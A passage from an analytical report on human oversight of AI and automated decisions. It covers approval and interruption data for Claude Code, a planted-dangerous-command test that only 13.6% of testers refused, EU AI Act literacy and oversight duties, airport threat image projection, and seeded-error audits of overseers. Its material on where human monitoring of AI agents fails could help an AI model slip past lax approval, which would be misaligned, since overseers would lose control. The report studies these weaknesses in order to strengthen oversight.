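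An outsider could have described Cigna's process and Allegheny County's in the same way, as software making a recommendation and a professional making the decision. Wilson, Swana and colleagues argue in *Humanwashing* (2026) that the phrase "human in the loop" lets organisations imply safety without explaining what the human does. Time per case is one of the easier things for an employer to disclose. It can show that a review was too short to be careful, as 1.2 seconds is, but it can't prove that a longer review was careful.

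### Supervising AI agents

All of these people decided separate cases, and each claim or application was on hold until they did. Many office workers now supervise AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, for instance by writing and running code. An agent may take dozens of actions before it finishes. Programmers were the first to use agents widely. According to Anthropic's economic research, people who use Claude Code, the company's programming agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

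Claude Code originally asked the user to approve each action, though users could turn the requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how this changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, this had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work between one instruction and the agent's next stop.)

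Anthropic interprets this as people no longer approving every step and instead watching for trouble. That is plausible and would be a sensible use of their time. But people who no longer approve each step have more occasion to interrupt, so the increase in interruptions doesn't show that they are watching closely. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in only 32% of interruptions, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If these shares hold for experienced users, they stepped in to correct the agent or add context in about 3% of turns. The technology site The Decoder read the same data less favourably, noting that experienced users give the agent much more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

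These figures, like the Polish ones, don't show which actions were mistakes, but a later study by the company does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. To test whether people would catch a dangerous request, the company had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study was measuring. During each session, one harmless request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command.

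Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more earlier requests. This looks like learned carelessness developing within a single session, although each tester met only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. By contrast, the airport screeners in the field studies, who knew what they were looking for and that someone was counting how many they caught, detected around 86% of artificial weapons.

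The 13.6% may not be typical. The testers were not working on their own code, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing bad could happen. Anthropic also published the result to support a product change that replaces most permission requests with an automated check. Independent figures would help, and Wilson and colleagues propose surveying people who work with AI about how often they override it. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that an approval button keeps people attentive.

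With the automated check, the agent carries on unless the check blocks an action or the user steps in. The user, who probably has other work to do in the meantime, is therefore a switch in Baum and Laux's terms, like a driver with Level 2 assistance. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, though the median turn lasted only about 45 seconds.

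An agent can ask for help, as a car can sound an alert. Claude Code stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on the most complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. These questions are useful if the agent can detect its own uncertainty, but the car in Tempe gave no useful warning before it hit Herzberg.

Two differences make the office safer than the road. First, Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions taken by agents built on its models are irreversible, although it used Claude to make the estimate and could not see everything its customers' systems did. Second, a programmer can judge the work before it starts and after it ends. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. Some of those rejections will reflect taste rather than error, but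 they suggest that people who approve many small requests still think about a large one, and an employer can decide which kind it asks them to review.

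## What EU law requires of employers, and how oversight could be tested

An employer decides what its overseers review, how much time they have and whether anyone checks their work. Uber rarely checked its test drivers, and Cigna's process gave its doctors about a second per claim, so nobody can count on employers to use these powers well without outside pressure. Two provisions of the AI Act might provide that pressure. Article 4 covers every organisation that develops AI or uses it at work, while Article 26(2) covers only deployers of high-risk systems.

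### The duty to promote AI literacy

Article 4 began to apply in February 2025. Its original wording, reproduced in Whittaker's *AI literacy*, required companies to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else operating AI for them. The Act did not define a sufficient level. The European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers* warned that just asking staff to read a system's instructions might be "ineffective and insufficient", which fits what happened with car manuals. But companies did not have to measure what any individual had learned, according to *Building AI literacy* (2025) by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

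In November 2025, the Commission proposed ending the duty on companies. Under the proposal, the Commission and the member states would instead have encouraged companies to train their staff. The Commission argued that a single obligation did not suit every kind of company and especially burdened small ones.

The European Parliament and the Council kept but weakened companies' AI literacy duty in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026. Companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking into account what their staff already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect. They do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

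The regulation's preamble cites the burden on smaller companies as a reason for the change. It cites no evidence on whether literacy training makes people better at catching errors, although that question seems at least as important.

The change may affect the recruiter less than it seems to, since his employer still does not have to test him. The main loss is that a regulator can no longer argue that a company broke Article 4 because its staff knew too little. Neither version of the article required practice with failures, the kind of training that looked most promising in the experiments.

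### Article 26(2) and the employer's four powers

Article 26(2) is stricter in one respect, because it requires the overseer to actually have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If the recruiter attends a course and learns nothing, his employer may have satisfied Article 4 but not Article 26(2). Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026) point out in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* that the 2026 amendment left the duties for high-risk systems unchanged in substance.

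The table compares the wording with the employer's four powers.

| Power | Relevant words | What the employer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Select | "competence" | Required in part: it must choose competent people, but the paragraph mentions no test of aptitude and no duty to move people who miss errors |
| Train | "training" | Required: the overseer must have the training he needs, but the paragraph doesn't mention practice with failures, refresher courses or an examination |
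| Supervise | "authority", "support" | Implied at most: support could include enough time and a manager who backs him when he overrides a score, but nobody has to watch how he works |
| Audit | None | Absent: the employer need not find out how many errors he catches |

How much this requires of employers depends on what "necessary" means. In the invented example, the recruiter had time in his day to check 72 of 200 rankings properly. If "necessary support" means whatever he needs to oversee the system effectively, his employer might be in breach however good his training was. If a help desk and a manual are enough, his employer has complied.

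A good argument supports the broader reading. Article 14 requires developers to make effective oversight possible, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the two articles belong together. They also argue that effectiveness means little if nobody assesses whether the measures worked. On that view, an employer that never measures its overseers' performance can't know whether it has complied. This reading would therefore require auditing, although the text doesn't mention it.

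Employers can wait before acting. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the duties for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028. The EU postponed both sets of duties, partly because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late.

Official guidance on oversight is also late. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explain which systems count as high-risk, and the Commission plans separate guidelines on what deployers must do. The final versions will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

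Under the draft, a company can't take its ranking software out of the high-risk category by having a recruiter approve each result, because human involvement "has no effect on the classification" (quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system*, 2026). Otherwise, a company could use token approvals to avoid the duty to provide competent oversight.

Laux and Ruschemeier identify a related gap in the rule that lets developers decide for themselves that certain systems pose no significant risk. One exception covers tools that are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. This exception doesn't account for the possibility that someone who has written down her view will change it when she sees the software's answer. It probably won't help makers of ranking software, because the Act always treats Annex III systems as high-risk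 if they profile people.

### Who is responsible for automation bias

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the Act names, and it appears only in the developer's duty to enable overseers "to remain aware" of it. But the developer does not control much of what causes the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier list the causes found by psychologists, including tiredness, conscientiousness, accountability, training, workload, the design of the screen and the people around the overseer. The developer of ranking software controls the screen and the instructions, while the recruiter's employer controls most of the rest.

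Laux and Ruschemeier think employers plausibly share the duty, as far as they control the causes, but Article 26 doesn't state this. They see a considerable risk that developers will only display a notice about automation bias. The drivers on Volvo's test track had received much fuller warnings than such a notice.

The division could also lead developers to make overseers too suspicious. A developer worried about its legal duty might design the screen to cast doubt on the software's answers. The recruiter would then reject more correct rankings, just as the Estonian pupils who had read about ChatGPT's weaknesses rejected more of its correct answers. Little of the harm would fall on the developer. Most would fall on the employer and on the applicants whose correct scores the recruiter had changed.

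Enforcement is difficult because awareness is a state of mind. A regulator would probably have to show that the recruiter deferred to the software, and a single decision can't show that, since he may have agreed with the score for good reasons. The regulator would need many decisions or an experiment that recreated his working conditions. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is the only practical route for now. A psychologist could examine what the overseer had been told and the time stamps on his decisions, though the time stamps would expose only the most hurried reviews.

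Proving automation bias also requires knowing what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier use an example from Langer and colleagues in which a developer treats a hiring process as unfair if any group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the software selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails the test. But selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, so the overseer or his manager may reasonably conclude that the process was fair. EU discrimination law doesn't rely on a fixed threshold. If the overseer approves the list, it is hard to tell whether he deferred to the software or made a defensible judgement.

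The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the Court of Justice considered whether the final decision depended decisively on the score, even though someone else formally made it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could satisfy the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. A company whose recruiters nearly always follow an automated score therefore runs a legal risk now, before December 2027.

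Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the "gold standard" would be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies will require anything so expensive. As a cheaper option, they propose that the technical standards refer to the current state of research, perhaps through a checklist that psychologists have verified. A checklist could make employers consider workload and screen design, but it would not measure how many errors their overseers miss.

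### What companies' training consists of

Most evidence on AI literacy programmes concerns whether companies have them, not what staff can do afterwards. In April 2025, the Dutch authority invited organisations to describe their approach. Of those that answered, 54% had AI literacy on management's agenda and another 35% partly did. PPC Land's *Dutch authority publishes AI literacy implementation guide* reports that only 22% monitored how their staff's AI literacy developed, while 45% did so in part and 33% did not.

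These figures probably overstate how well organisations are doing overall, because responding was voluntary and the authority assumed that many respondents were ahead of the rest. An organisation could also answer yes to "monitoring" if it only counts how many people have finished a course.

The Commission's public collection of literacy practices held more than 40 examples by November 2025, including formal courses, workshops, awareness events and peer learning, according to European Digital Innovation Hubs (2025). Velasco and colleagues at the think tank Interface argue that company training tends to focus on productivity. It teaches people to use the tools well, but an overseer needs to know how they fail. A recruiter could become skilled at writing prompts and still not notice that the software ranks candidates with career breaks too low.

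Velasco and colleagues also found no published evidence that any AI literacy programme, public or private, achieves what Article 4 required. They were mainly discussing the old wording, and the new wording is easier to satisfy because a company only has to take suitable measures. The updated web version, Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), leaves out the finding about evidence but cites no programme shown to work. Both versions note that researchers designed existing AI literacy tests for students and the general public.

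Under their own proposal, basic awareness training would need only a record that it took place, but anyone who oversees a high-risk system would need a documented assessment of competence, repeated at least once a year or whenever the system changes. This goes further than the wording of Article 26(2) and would improve on an attendance list. However, an annual examination measures what the recruiter can do when he knows someone is testing him, and Vasquez also passed her tests.

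### How airports test their screeners

Airports can test screeners during ordinary work by adding artificial weapons to X-rays of real bags, a method called threat image projection. The screener presses a button if she suspects something, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was artificial. If it was, she examines the image again without it, so the passenger's bag is still checked. If it wasn't, staff search the bag.

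The idea is older than airport screening. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace it to a 1964 text by the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who noted that people had often suggested something similar for radar operators and industrial inspection.

Airports typically add these images to between 1% and 4% of bags. This helps counter the prevalence effect and gives screeners feedback that they almost never get from real work. EU rules require extra training for a screener whose detection rate falls below a set threshold. Unlike the AI Act, EU aviation law therefore makes employers act on a measurement of how many threats each person catches.

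Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), examined how good the measurement is. They analysed about 1.2 million artificial threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. One question was how many threats a screener must see before her score reflects her ability more than luck. They measured this as reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people:

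reliability = variance of true ability / (variance of true ability + variance of error)

When the average detection rate was below 90%, about 100 artificial threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first impression or for comparing groups. Decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining, need at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. On average over the four years, reaching 0.8 required 214 threats per screener and reaching 0.9 required 481. A screener saw 345 in a typical half-year.

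The researchers also compared these scores with covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found the item in 79% of the 1,184 tests. A screener who scored one standard deviation higher on artificial threats had almost 50% higher odds of finding the item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. The scores therefore help predict how well screeners detect real items. But screeners detected a larger share of the artificial threats than of the items in the covert tests, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that someone would catch 90% of real weapons.

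One reason is that some of the images look fake. Screeners who rated a sample for Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger's *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* judged that 34% of the images contained visible artifacts, showed an unrealistic scenario or both. Screeners may also recognise images they have seen before. Detection rates rose over the four years at the airport Buser and colleagues studied, but the researchers could not tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity with the images.

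The rise also made the scores less useful for comparing people. As more screeners approached a perfect score, the differences between them shrank, and the number of threats needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90%.

Another weakness of the system at this airport was that it recorded hits and misses but not proper false alarms, so a screener who sent every bag to be searched would have scored 100%. Some systems solve this by inserting complete images of bags, including bags known to be harmless.

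### A test with 50 seeded errors

The hiring company could do something similar with seeded errors, which are known faults placed among real cases. It might invent an applicant who meets every requirement, attach a very low score to the CV and put it in the recruiter's normal queue. It would also add invented applicants whose scores are correct, to see how often he rejects a score that is right.

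Suppose that he catches 40 of 50 seeded errors. His catch rate is 80%, but he might have been lucky or unlucky with those 50. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true catch rates reasonably compatible with the result:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate (0.8), *n* is the number of seeded errors (50), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The resulting interval is about 67% to 89%, which is wide but would rule out both a recruiter who approves everything and one who misses almost nothing.

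If the company seeds four errors a day, he will have seen 50 in less than three weeks. Waiting for 50 real errors would take much longer. If the software gets one ranking in 1,000 wrong, he would have to review about 50,000 rankings. At 200 a day, that would take him 250 working days. Someone else would also have to recheck those rankings to find the errors, which would take 5,000 hours at six minutes each.

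| Seeded errors | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate | Rankings needed to meet as many real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% | 10,000 |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% | 50,000 |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% | 200,000 |

The test errors have to be planted in the recruiter's ordinary work. In the earlier invented example, he caught 60% of the errors in cases he checked fully but only about 22% of errors overall. A classroom test with plenty of time would give a figure close to 60%, while errors planted in his normal queue would give one close to 22%, which is the rate that matters to applicants.

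With one real error in 1,000 rankings, four seeded errors a day also raise the share of wrong rankings he sees from 0.1% to about 2%. The prevalence effect suggests that he will then catch more errors, including real ones. But if the company runs the test for three weeks and then stops, his catch rate may fall below the one it measured, a problem airports avoid by testing continuously.

A company could use the same method to test its training. It could give a randomly chosen half of its recruiters practice with failures and seed errors in everyone's work. For an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 80% in the share of errors caught, each half would need about 290 seeded errors, or more if recruiters differ a lot. Ten recruiters receiving four errors each a day would reach that number in eight working days. Repeating the test six months later would show whether the benefit had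 lasted.

Seeding can also reveal problems with the job itself, such as the decline that airports found among screeners with a high workload. An employer that found the same pattern could shorten sessions or slow the queue, then check whether the catch rate improved.

### Why certificates and override rates are not enough

Most companies already record who has finished a course, and many can count how often each recruiter changes the software's rankings. Neither measure can replace the test. In this invented example, two recruiters each review 10,000 rankings, 10 of which are wrong.

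| | Recruiter A | Recruiter B |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the course | Yes | Yes |
| Rankings changed | 100 | 100 |
| Real errors among the rankings changed | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Seeded errors caught | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 |

The company would normally see only the first two rows, where the recruiters look identical. But 99 of Recruiter B's 100 changes made a correct ranking worse. The third row matters most, and nobody can fill it in without rechecking all 20,000 rankings. The seeded errors give a good estimate of it if they resemble the real ones.

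### Objections to seeded errors

Planted errors may not resemble real ones. The company can only plant errors it has thought of, and obvious ones are the easiest to invent. A recruiter might notice every time a strong candidate gets an absurdly low score, yet miss a small penalty for career breaks, which shows up only across many rankings. Where experts disagree, the company can't plant an error because it doesn't know the right answer.

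Staff may also learn to recognise the planted cases. Invented CVs could share a writing style, as artificial weapons share visual artifacts, and colleagues will tell each other what to look for. The company could instead plant disguised versions of the software's real mistakes and replace them often. Occasional audits of real decisions, like the airport's covert tests, would show whether staff who score well on planted errors also catch real ones. Planting a fake CV has some value if it makes a recruiter read every CV, but less if he relaxes as soon as he has found it. Buser and colleagues describe a similar danger at airports, where a screener may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no artificial threat.

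Planting errors in real decisions to test oversight can hurt people. If the company gave a real applicant a false low score and the recruiter missed it, the applicant could lose the job because of the test. Invented applicants avoid this, as long as the software removes them before anyone draws up a shortlist and they don't push real applicants down the ranking. The company also has to keep the invented applicants out of the data used to retrain the system.

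Testing someone who monitors a running system is harder, because a planted error takes effect unless they stop it. For example, it would be dangerous to make a car steer towards a pedestrian to check whether the test driver is paying attention. A company can plant the error in a simulation instead, or add a hidden safeguard that blocks the action if the overseer misses it. But simulations lose some of the realism that makes planted errors useful, and if a safeguard reliably blocks the action, the company may not need the overseer for that kind of error.

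Testing also costs money and strains goodwill. Someone has to write the cases and confirm the right answers, and recruiters spend time on applicants who don't exist. Uber's managers held back from watching their test drivers partly because they didn't want the drivers to feel spied on. Staff may accept the test more readily if they know about it in advance, as airport screeners do, and if the company uses the results to change workloads and training before using them to punish anyone.

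The unreliability of scores based on 50 cases is also a good reason not to punish anyone for them. At the airport, 100 artificial threats gave a reliability of about 0.7. By the formula Buser and colleagues used to predict reliability from the number of threats, 50 would give only about 0.54, so nearly half of the variation between people's scores would be due to chance. The company could instead pool a whole team's results to find out whether its oversight works, without ranking individuals.

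The law limits how closely an employer can monitor its overseers. Their test results are personal data, so the GDPR applies. The AI Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, so an employer generally can't use a camera that infers from a recruiter's face that he is bored. The Act's preamble treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion, so the drowsiness monitors used in test cars may be allowed. The employer can count how many seeded errors the recruiter catches without using a camera or AI. If it used an AI system to evaluate his performance, that system would probably also be high-risk, and the employer would have to assign someone to oversee it.
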